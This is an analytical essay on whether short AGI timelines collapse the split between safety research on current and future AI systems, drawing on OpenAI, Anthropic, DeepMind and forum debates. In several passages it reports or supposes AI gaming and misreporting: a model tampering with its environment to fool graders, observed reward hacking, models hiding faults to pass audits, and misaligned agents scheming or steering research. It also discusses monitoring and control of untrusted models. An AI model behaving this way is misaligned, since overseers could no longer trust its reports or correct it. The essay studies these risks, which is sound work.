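# Short AGI timelines and the split between safety work on future and current AI systems

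## The two kinds of safety work and why laboratories separated them

Companies that build large AI models have often divided their research on preventing harm from AI into two kinds. Research on models that people already use or soon will is usually called current-system safety work. Future-system safety work studies systems that nobody has built yet, especially systems so capable that no person could check their work. The division seemed natural while those future systems looked decades away. If they are only a few years away, research on them starts to resemble preparation for the next product launch, and the reasons for separating the two kinds of work need to be reexamined.

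### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless we know which definition the forecaster used. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists that definition alongside two others. A 1997 definition from writing on international security describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation. A 2023 scheme from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has five levels of AGI, and a system need only match unskilled people to reach the lowest. A chatbot could reach that level and still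 fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes AGI as a system that does well across a wide range of mental tasks, as people do, without necessarily beating the best people at any of them. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI that is far more capable than people in almost every field.

Timelines are beliefs about when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, best expressed as probabilities spread over many dates. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability in the next few years. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, because it worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a short-timeline belief that the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding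 within two years.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2023 the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, described it that July to Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People compare several answers from a model and pick the one they prefer, and the model is trained on their choices. This method assumes that people can tell which answer is better.

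### The Superalignment announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, gave the clearest statement of the division. It announced that a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over those four years. One source familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

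OpenAI justified the team by arguing that superintelligence seemed far off but might arrive within the decade. It also argued that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that they will stop working at some point because people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it spoke of superintelligence rather than AGI because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and chose the harder target.

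The team planned to first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a great deal of computing power to solve the rest of the alignment problem. This required a training method that would work reliably on tasks people find hard to judge, as well as automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, researchers would train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their own methods detected the misalignment.

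OpenAI described the new work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. It said other staff would keep handling problems including misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained what had happened to OpenAI's earlier alignment team. In 2022 the team had two parts. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that had not come up yet. Then ChatGPT became a big product, and making it a good one took far more RLHF work than a research team could do. The practical work spread through the rest of the company until it occupied probably more than a hundred people. The scalable part became the core of Superalignment, which had about 20 people in the summer of 2023.

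On this account, ChatGPT's success contributed at least as much to the split as any theory about superintelligence. The account may be incomplete, because Leike was recruiting at the time and had little reason to dwell on budgets or rivalries.

### Four differences

Safety work on current AI systems includes training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. For future systems, some researchers are looking for a way to judge answers that no human expert can verify.

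Engineers can attack an existing chatbot, record where it fails, retrain it and attack it again. Leike told Wiblin that this sort of work, which includes fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals), belonged with the ChatGPT product, while his own team took on alignment problems "that we don't really have yet". He gave the example of code. GPT-4 did not write whole complicated programs, and it was not capable enough to plant a Trojan (hidden malicious code) that its users would fail to spot. A later model might be able to do so. Researchers who want to study that later model now have to use a stand-in. One idea Leike described to Filan was to train a present model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and then see how hard it is to catch.

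The two tasks also differ in lead time, the time from starting a project to using its result in a real system. A better way of training refusals can go into the next version of a chatbot. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI had GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it to the public and used the time for safety tests and alignment work. Anything meant to help GPT-4 therefore had to be ready within those months. Superalignment had a much longer schedule. Leike told Filan that he wanted a good idea of the right techniques after two years and a mostly finished automated researcher after three, which left a fourth year for superintelligence.

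Someone with the right training can check the chatbot's output by reading a reply and seeing whether it contains the instructions. In the second task, the problem is that people can't check the output this way. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that RLHF trains a model to avoid only the mistakes that people would find. A model whose errors nobody notices gets the same ratings as one that makes no errors. His team's main answer was scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate hard work. For instance, a second model points to a suspected bug in a long program, and a person checks that one claim, which is much easier than finding every bug unaided. The team also had to find out whether such help keeps working as the claims themselves get harder to check.

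The two kinds of work also have different deadlines. A company sets the launch date for a chatbot, and if the refusals are not good enough by then, managers can see what a delay would cost. Nobody sets the date when an AI system will give answers that people cannot judge, so a team working on future systems has to base its schedule on its own beliefs about timelines. Leike told Filan that four years was a period his team could realistically plan for, and short enough that the results might still be useful if progress turned out to be fast. Slower progress would give the team more time, and faster progress would force it to change the plan.

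### Where the differences come apart

In 2023 the four differences coincided closely enough for "current" and "future" to stand for all of them, but they don't have to coincide. Suppose a model already on sale writes a program longer than anyone will read. The model exists and work on it follows the company's release calendar, yet people cannot fully check what it produces. Even in 2023, Leike told Wiblin only that people could judge ChatGPT's answers "for the most part".

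Research on future systems can also be useful early. Leike wanted his team's methods to help align GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model, because without a test like that the team could not tell whether it was making progress. Companies may also have to answer the hardest alignment questions under commercial deadlines. Leike described to Filan a case in which a model is probably aligned but a few experts still have doubts, and the company loses a billion dollars for every week it waits. The figure was invented, but the concern was one reason he cared so much about measuring alignment precisely.

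Jailbreaks are hard to assign to either kind of safety work. Leike listed jailbreak resistance among the research problems for much smarter systems. But when a listener asked why OpenAI did not eliminate GPT-4's jailbreaks before moving on to stronger models, he told Wiblin that fixing those jailbreaks would not help very much with aligning superintelligence. Both answers can be right if the fixes that work on GPT-4 fail on its successors, but people disagree about how much researchers can learn from one generation of models about the next.

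OpenAI soon added a team whose work fell between current and future systems. *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the team, called Preparedness, which would assess dangerous capabilities in everything from OpenAI's near-future models to AGI-level ones. McKay's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reported that Safety Systems would now cover misuse of current models, Superalignment would cover future superintelligent models, and Preparedness would cover frontier models. Its work resembled that of both other teams. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), Preparedness would forecast risks to gain lead time for safety measures, as a team working on future systems might. But its assessments also directly affected releases, since OpenAI would deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's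 *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems", which makes it even harder to draw a sharp line between work on current systems and work on future ones.

Academics had already run into the same trouble with the terms "near-term" and "long-term." In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers in AI ethics and society used these terms to divide their field. They were writing about a research community, but much of their diagnosis also applies to teams inside a laboratory. One author they cite defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today and long-term issues as those that depend on much more advanced AI. Because the first definition is based on date and the second on technology, an issue can easily fit both.

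Prunkl and Whittlestone found four dimensions under the two words:

- **Capabilities:** whether the research concerns present AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the issues are well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

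Each is a matter of degree, and a project can rate high on one and low on another. For example, current algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers neglected such questions because neither camp claimed them.

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for taking superintelligence seriously as a threat, relying on a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether work on the risk today was important and could achieve anything. They accept that someone who expects very fast progress over the next few years has more reason to prepare now than someone who expects time to deal with today's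 problems first. But priorities also depend on beliefs about how severe the harms would be, what people owe to future generations, and whether early research can help, and a change in timelines does not settle those questions.

Their scheme does not match the four differences exactly. Capabilities corresponds to whether the system exists. Certainty describes how well researchers understand a problem, not whether anyone can check a machine's answer. Release dates are not among the four dimensions, though they affect many decisions inside a company.

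Suppose the staff of a laboratory come to believe AGI is three years away. The researchers who study future systems now have less time to produce results and may soon have to meet a launch date, but people are no better at checking such a system's answers. The laboratory has to decide what to research, including whether problems that only much stronger systems would pose still deserve attention apart from the faults of the present model. It also has to decide how soon a result must be usable to be worth starting on, and whether the work belongs to a separate team or to the people who prepare models for release. OpenAI had not fully settled who should do the work even in 2023. It expected many teams to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and Leike told Wiblin that the promised computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so another group that was better at running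 methods on a large scale might end up using much of it.

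## The case that short timelines end the split

A laboratory that expects AGI in three years has little use for a safety technique that will take ten. Some researchers have drawn on that thought to argue, in effect, against keeping the two kinds of safety work apart. In numbered steps the argument runs:

1. AI powerful enough to do catastrophic harm will arrive within a few years.
2. Developers will build it with the methods they use today, or something close to them.
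3. Safety research can help with that AI only if its results are usable when the AI arrives.
4. Therefore, safety research for that AI must be usable on the models that developers are building now.

If AGI timelines are short, the problems OpenAI gave its Superalignment team in 2023 and those it left with the ChatGPT staff concern the same few generations of models, and researchers working on either set have about the same amount of time to solve them.

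The premises don't quite support the conclusion. Researchers might invent a technique that works only on models stronger than any in use, and finish it the month before such a model appears. The technique would be ready in time but useless on today's chatbots. Ruling this out requires two more assumptions: that nobody should trust a dangerous system to an untested technique, and that present models are the only ones available for testing. Most people who make the argument would probably accept both, but they would then also have to believe that tests on present models are a good guide to later ones.

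### Why present methods matter

The idea that AGI may come from present methods is older than the worry that it may come soon. In November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Paul Christiano argued for studying what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can do what people do but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano, who later helped develop RLHF, put the chance of this at more than 10%.

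Christiano argued against putting off alignment work until people knew what AGI would look like. If prosaic AGI was possible, he said, they might know already. He thought that having the finished AI to experiment on would make researchers several times more efficient, but would not give them an idea of how to proceed if they had none. He also considered the case where AGI might take any of several forms, each needing its own approach to alignment, and the most likely form has probability p. Researchers who wait until they know the form will be at most 1/p times as efficient as those who start now on the most likely one. If p is one quarter, they will be at most four times as efficient.

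Christiano also gave early arrival extra weight. His rough guess was that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if AI came within fifteen years as if it came later. On that guess, someone who gives early arrival a probability of only 10% should put slightly more than half of the total weight on it (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). This result depends almost entirely on the factor of ten, which he based on simple rules of thumb about diminishing returns.

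But fifteen years from 2016 is 2031, which leaves plenty of time for slow research. Christiano described the alignment proposals of the time as research projects with unpredictable and possibly long timetables, and he wanted people to get on with them. So he gave a reason to study future systems through present methods, but no reason to insist on results for the next model. He also said that prosaic AGI is much more likely if AGI comes soon. That seems right, because there would be little time to invent a different way of building it. Anyone who expects AGI in three years therefore has a fair reason to expect it to come from present methods.

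### Planning with the date fixed

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that is about to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. He called his method nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if the key events happen very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Magma thinks it can build the system within a year by giving a model human feedback on many different tasks. It has six months to two years to take special precautions before a less careful developer is likely to deploy something similar.

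Because Magma has no time for a ten-year programme, Karnofsky considers methods that people had already proposed. Magma could have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train on them, or try to read a model's motives from its internal state. In 2022 these methods were mostly research on future systems, and Karnofsky said that nobody could yet do much of the third, but Magma would be using them to prepare for a launch.

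His example of what can go wrong comes from ordinary product work. A user asks for a program, and the model writes one that seems to work but also corrupts the development environment to make the program look better than it is. Graders who miss the tampering reward it, and the model becomes more inclined to look for such tricks.

Karnofsky assumed the short timeline and the present methods as an exercise. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, presented the short timeline as a forecast. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he was giving his own opinion. His median guess was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss of capability. He thought that people with longer timelines should still give this at least a 10% chance, and that 10% was enough to make a plan necessary. He imagined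 a company telling him that it fully expected AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan if it caused a delay of no more than three months.

He assumed that, with two or three years left, nobody would make a major breakthrough in scalable oversight or in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that developers would be working with improved versions of their existing tools. He then set two minimum requirements: nobody must be able to steal the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully, meaning pursuing hidden goals of its own without anyone detecting or stopping it.

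Hobbhahn divided the work into two layers. The first contains what he thought any acceptable plan must include:

- keeping a model's written reasoning readable and true to the real reasons for its actions
- close monitoring of that reasoning and of what the model does
- methods for getting work out of a model that nobody trusts while containing the damage it could do
- a much better understanding of when and why models scheme
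- tests of what models can do and tend to do, and strong security

The second layer contains work he considered important but less so:

- improvements to present alignment training, such as RLHF
- fundamental research on interpretability, scalable oversight and superalignment
- openness about companies' safety plans
- a culture that puts safety first

So much of what OpenAI had created its Superalignment team to do ended up in the second layer. Hobbhahn liked that research and wanted it to continue, but he thought it was too risky to work out the fundamentals first with so little time. He asked the researchers to also try their best existing tools on realistic cases, for example by building the best detector of bad behaviour they could for a leading company's newest model.

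The first layer includes unfinished research as well as engineering. Nobody had a settled way to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects the real reasons for its actions, and Hobbhahn wanted hundreds of tests for it. This work comes first because researchers can do it on existing models and because the answer would change how a company guards the next one.

Scalable oversight fares much better in a plan with a slightly later date. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman (2024) called it the central pillar of the alignment work that developers must finish before transformative AI. Bowman leads a safety research group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was also speaking for himself. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over any job people can do remotely, including AI research, and assumed that it would probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all. That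 allows about twice as much time as Hobbhahn did. The dates probably explain only part of the disagreement, but a difference of a few years can decide whether a whole field of research counts as usable in time.

Bowman also had a commercial reason for bringing the two kinds of work together. A company might get by with aligning only an AI research assistant that its own staff use under close expert supervision. He thought this would leave the company in a very delicate situation, because it would soon want to sell such systems, both to spread their benefits and to stay in business. It couldn't do that with an alignment method that depends on constant expert attention. On this view, research on aligning transformative AI has to meet product standards almost from the start.

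But Bowman's plan still divides the work, by period instead of by team. The first chapter, Preparation, lasts until transformative AI arrives. He leaves most work on methods for aligning AI far beyond human ability to the second chapter, when he hopes automated researchers will do much of it. His plan moves part of the older research on future systems into the work on upcoming models and postpones most of the rest.

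Hobbhahn's three-month limit also affects what belongs on his list. A reader named Akash replied to the post that Hobbhahn was assuming governments would not react in time, and that a plan in which they curb the race or supervise development closely would look very different. If governments or companies can hold back a dangerous system until safety research catches up, research that comes too late is still useless, but the deadline is later. Karnofsky had allowed for this. He wanted Magma to gather evidence of misalignment and, if the threat was serious, use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. Hobbhahn deliberately chose the harsher assumption to see what one could do in a bad case, so his list is not necessarily right for every case in which AGI is near.

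### Measures that could be ready at any time

A company can act on much of this without being convinced that AGI is close. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI, by which they mean a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that developers will have it by 2030.

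Since time may be short, they want an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put its safety measures in place quickly if it had to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way developers already build models. They acknowledge that these measures are more ad hoc and have rough edges, and that some other approaches might give stronger and more general theoretical guarantees. But those approaches may not be ready in time, and engineers could have the ad hoc measures sooner.

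Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity. They expect no large, sudden jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. OpenAI has made a similar argument. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and cause runaway progress, in which case a company might pass through several levels of capability very quickly. Continuity would let them test their approach at each new level and find out which of their beliefs no longer hold. It also lets them plan for the next several increases in scale and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

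This argument requires much less than a confident forecast. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at one in five can still want safety measures that are ready at short notice, because they would be badly needed if AGI came early and of some use if it came late. But a less confident forecast also supports a weaker conclusion. Shah and colleagues think that quick measures suit a leading developer's main safety programme, but that slower research deserves investment too. Their examples are agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose), the science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as its designers specified.

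### Three conclusions

People who invoke short timelines against the split may be drawing any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Laboratories should shift effort towards work they could use soon.
2. They should treat safety research on current and future systems as one research problem.
3. They should put everyone who does that research in one team.

The case for shifting effort also needs a premise about the value of one more researcher. Research that would have been ready in 2035 is no help if AGI comes in 2028, but AGI may not come in 2028. A laboratory should have its next hire build monitors instead of studying theory only if the early dates are likely enough, or early results valuable enough, to outweigh what it loses if AGI takes twenty years. People also have to be able to do the other job, and an expert in the theory of rational choice may not be much good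 at building monitors. Still, the case for shifting effort is the easiest of the conclusions to defend, and Hobbhahn, Bowman, and Shah and colleagues all accept some version of it.

A laboratory can treat the two kinds of work as one research problem only if it believes that current models fail in much the same ways as later ones will, so that a fix for one teaches researchers something about the other. Whether this is true depends more on how AGI is built than on when it arrives. There might still be one problem if AGI came in 2050 from much larger versions of current systems, but researchers could face two problems, with almost no time to solve them, if it came in 2028 after a design change that made models' reasoning unreadable.

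There is some evidence of a resemblance. Karnofsky's tampering program was hypothetical in 2022, but Anthropic has since found signs of related behaviour during ordinary product development. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) reports that tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Anthropic reduced the problem, though not completely, by adjusting its standard training. However, people could still recognise this behaviour when they saw it, which they could not do in the hardest future cases.

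The two kinds of work can also conflict. Hobbhahn points out that training a model to resist jailbreaks could make it less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct it or shut it down. A chatbot sold to the public needs to resist jailbreaks. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research, and gives access only to highly trusted staff, can skip that training and may care more about corrigibility. So a laboratory might want to train the two models differently even if it built both in the same month.

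A forecast of when AGI will arrive isn't enough to justify putting everyone in one team. People would also have to learn more from each other inside one team than across several, by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of merging. None of the planners concluded that everyone should be in one team. Hobbhahn did object to one kind of separation, in which a company builds the most capable model it can and only then applies its safety procedures. He wanted tests throughout training, because a sufficiently capable model could do harm before it was finished. But he also wanted every laboratory to have a full team just for building and running monitors.

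A laboratory could accept every premise about timelines and still have good reasons to keep several teams. Shah and colleagues advise separating the red team, which attacks safety measures to find their weaknesses, from the people who design those measures, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Bowman wants Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team to stay close to the daily work, but not to contribute so much that its members can no longer judge that work.

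### Whether usable work is enough

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent a couple of decades in cognitive neuroscience, thinks that even if a laboratory shifted its effort towards usable work, that work would mostly fail to align anything. He commented that Hobbhahn's plan, like most of the replies to it, included little about alignment techniques. In his view, containment works only until it fails, and tests and readable reasoning help only if a company stops using a model that it catches scheming, which a company in a race may not do. Herd later wrote that people had offered fairly complete plans for control and interpretability, but that these were aids and backstops, and someone still needed to produce a plan that ended with an aligned AGI.

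Bowman says in his checklist that before AI becomes far more capable than people, developers must have completely solved alignment or some problem almost as hard. One reader made the related complaint that he named no concrete research bets for doing so, and suspected that few plausible ones exist.

This is a serious objection, because research must be ready in time to help, but a laboratory that chooses projects by their delivery dates could finish them on time and still have an inadequate programme. Herd wanted people to work out in detail how present alignment techniques would behave in more capable and independent models, rather than have everyone return to slow theory. He suggested training such models above all to follow instructions, and dropping the attempt to give them ethics of their own. He admitted that this is hard to reconcile with selling them, since a company needs its model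 to refuse harmful instructions from customers.

The best reply is the "bumpers" strategy in Bowman's Anthropic essay, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. He concedes that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt will work, but he thinks they can catch and fix the failures. Developers would train a model by present methods and audit it at several points, using many different techniques. If they found a sign of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release. The aim is to align the model, not just contain it. The strategy works only if the process ends after fairly few rounds and a model that passes the audits really is aligned.

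Bowman expects both to be fairly likely for early AGI because he expects it to differ from present models more in degree than in kind. He said in 2025 that developers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a problem that escaped every test would also be hard to notice afterwards. Herd thinks the good behaviour of language models so far is almost no evidence of how more capable successors will behave. He expects these successors to reason about their goals, whereas present models act more from habit. If he is right, success with present models may not carry over.

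The method can also undermine its own audits. Each time developers retrain a model that failed an audit and then repeat the audit, they favour models that can pass it, including any that pass by hiding their faults. Anthropic considers it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent and varied audits could go through thousands of rounds without making the audits unreliable. With only two or three kinds of audit and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a misaligned model through. The reply to Herd therefore depends on having many good ways to detect misalignment. Some of the most important ones come from interpretability, which is one of the fields in Hobbhahn's second layer.

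Bowman accepts that his assumptions will probably start to fail once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing methods may then no longer align it, and it may get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research.

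## The case for keeping long-horizon research

Several arguments for keeping long-horizon research, which takes years to produce anything usable, are compatible with AGI being near. One builds on Bowman's hope that early AGI systems will do much of the safety research, although his own plan postpones long-horizon work. If large numbers of AI systems will soon be doing research, someone will have to tell them what to study, and a half-built theory might help with that even if people could never have finished it. Other arguments rely on the difference between AGI and superintelligence, or on the claim that quick methods will fail anyway.

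### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, made the argument from hand-off, which means passing unfinished research to AI systems able to continue it. His post on the forum LessWrong is only three paragraphs long, and its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems able to do alignment research may appear within years or even months.
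2. People can direct those systems along a line of research only as well as they already understand it.
3. Partial progress now improves that understanding.
4. So partial progress is worth something even if the people making it have no hope of finishing.

Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov had in mind agent foundations and decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. He contrasted them with interpretability and with methods for containing untrusted models, which could plausibly be useful soon. His argument doesn't require a significant chance that AGI will come late, so even someone who was sure of AGI in three years could accept it.

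Planning to hand research over to future AIs does change what a theorist should produce. One reader, Kabir Kumar, suggested retitling Nesov's post to say that the value of long-horizon research lies in prompting future AIs. Another, who writes as Mis-Understandings, thought the most useful things to hand over were a way to verify an approach and some evidence about whether it can work. A third compared the problem to research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data on very slow processes. An AI that arrives in 2030 can't go back and collect ten years of measurements. That is a good reason for people to start collecting them now, but decision theory has little data of this kind.

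Nikola Jurkovic, in the most popular reply to Nesov, argued that researchers who plan to hand their work off to AI agents should have different priorities from those who expect to finish it themselves. Agents will pursue an agenda only if the people running them choose it, or if the agents choose it and people defer to them. Work on an agenda that a laboratory's leaders don't respect will therefore probably be wasted. Jurkovic thought researchers should put much of their effort into building credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. He also expected a period in which agents are very good at engineering but poor at managing research, when companies will want human experts with recognised credentials to supervise them. He advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. He acknowledged that some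 of this advice conflicts, since working software may be the best way to win a sceptical manager's respect.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, found from public sources that staff at the leading companies still set the higher-level directions of research, although AI agents carry out most of the work. They expect companies to start delegating decisions about direction soon. If they are right, theorists who want to persuade human managers may not have long to do it.

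John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, told Jurkovic that laboratory leaders would hardly matter. He argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that as long as one of the best kept selling its newest models, researchers elsewhere could use them on any agenda. In his view, they needed skill in using AI researchers far more than a laboratory's approval. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still have much more computing power. He expected them to shift it towards their own projects once AI could automate research, leaving outsiders unable to compete.

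Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and only one of them needed to sell access. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research. Teixeira was more concerned with relative speed. Finishing a theory sooner does no good if catastrophic AI comes sooner still, so he thought anyone trying to speed up long-horizon research would have to convince the laboratories that it was worth pursuing.

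Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion of Nesov's post, gave reasons why companies might stop selling their best models. The models might become so useful for cyberattacks that lawsuits and political pressure would push companies to end public access, or companies might earn more by using the models themselves. If progress sped up enough, the gap in ability between the leader's model and that of a developer 90 days behind could be as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Outsiders would then need special access to the leader's model.

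Later developments partly support Teixeira and Ruthenis. Pistillo and colleagues describe the agents that companies use internally as the real frontier of AI capabilities, and they cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. No university department could afford to run that many. But how much this matters may depend on the subject. A mathematician working on decision theory might get most of the benefit from a few good models, while someone whose theory needs testing on newly trained models would need a company's resources.

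Even with access, people would have to trust the AI that took over the work. The commenter Haiku objected to Nesov that the AI that people want as an assistant is itself misaligned. Kumar thought the argument assumed that an AI able to help a great deal would have little agency. Someone replied that an AI could be that helpful with little agency, because current systems were, but this was in 2025, before companies were running agents by the tens of thousands. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent with power over research decisions could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or steer its company towards models harder to monitor.

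Nesov has part of an answer, because people who already have an agenda need to rely less on the AI's choice of topic. But an AI can still work dishonestly on a topic people chose, so the suggestion to hand over a way to verify results seems like the most important one in the discussion. Formal mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it, though someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the system people are worried about.

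AI help with safety theory might also come too late. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no clear gap between when AI can do expert-level research on its own and when powerful agents are deployed at scale. If so, the AI that could finish the theory would arrive along with the systems the theory was meant to make safe. The essay also argues that there is no single brilliant insight waiting for an AI scientist to discover. That makes it less likely that one theory will solve the whole problem, but a more modest theory could still be one safeguard among several.

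The objection that most limits Nesov's conclusion is that time spent on deep theory can't be spent on monitoring existing models or getting governments to act. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, agreed that some thought about a problem is probably better than none, and that a future AI would be better off with half a paper on decision theory than with nothing. But he guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He also doubted that agent foundations was pointing in the right direction, and if it wasn't, passing it on could entrench bad ideas. A smaller amount of better guidance, perhaps about method or verification, might be more useful.

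He gave no calculation for the factor of ten, so it only indicates how large he thought the loss was. Despite its title, Nesov's post doesn't rule out a loss that large. His reasoning shows that unfinished work keeps some value when time is short, but a laboratory still has to compare that value with what the same people could do elsewhere.

Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have spent years on theory would welcome an argument that theory still matters. Haiku called the argument "cope". The suspicion doesn't show that any step of the argument is false, and people who build monitors have careers to protect too. But it does suggest checking whether individual theorists have changed how they work. If Jurkovic is right, a theorist who takes hand-off seriously should be rewriting the agenda so that others can pick it up, postponing the engineering, and looking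 for ways to check an AI's answers. A theorist who cites the argument but changes nothing probably has some other reason for continuing.

Hand-off is a good argument for continuing some long-horizon research. It also gives some reason to judge that research by its own standard, since stating an unsolved problem clearly can be a success even if it doesn't improve any model this year. But it isn't a reason for a separate team, and Jurkovic's advice would, if anything, bring theorists closer to the people who run the agents.

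### AGI is not superintelligence

David Manheim strongly agreed with Nesov and added another reason to keep slow research. He wrote that superintelligence might come long after the first rough version of AGI, and that aligning AGI doesn't necessarily solve the risks of superintelligence. He complained that people treated the outcome they thought most likely as certain, and so undervalued research that would matter a great deal if events took another course.

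Forecasters distinguish AGI from superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate predictions for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. If AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040, a ten-year research project that starts in 2026 would finish eight years after AGI but four years before superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of agent foundations, came to think that timelines were too short for that research to have much impact. In Manheim's view, a short timeline to AGI doesn't by itself justify that conclusion.

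The gap could be long for political as well as technical reasons. Governments might restrict what AGI systems may do, companies might limit where they use them, and people might continue to supervise them closely. On an optimistic view, these measures could control AGI for a decade or two, even if they were too weak to control superintelligence. Those years would be useful only if someone was working on how to control superintelligence.

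The case also depends on the alignment of far more capable systems being a different problem from the alignment of current ones. The main reason to think it is different is OpenAI's point about the limits of human supervision. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the same criticism of methods like RLHF. Some defenders of mathematical research also draw a comparison with physics. Physicists could not trust their everyday intuitions at very small scales and had to rely on abstract mathematics, which in time gave them better intuitions. Similarly, what researchers learned from chatbots may be of little use for understanding far more capable systems.

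The comparison shows how mathematics might help, but critics have asked for cases in which it did. One answer is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Theorists worried about this years before engineers were studying models that learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it competently in new situations. Critics reply that the early work was conceptual and contained little mathematics, which seems a fair objection. The example supports thinking ahead about problems that current models don't have yet more than it supports using mathematics to do so.

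Manheim's argument is weakest on dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation labels a rough note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that the earliest date would probably come with a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from that point to superintelligence. One reason is that AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improvements are the fastest, and AI will probably automate them first, so an early takeoff is likely to depend mainly on software. Another reason is that if each small gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, progress will be slow both before and after AGI.

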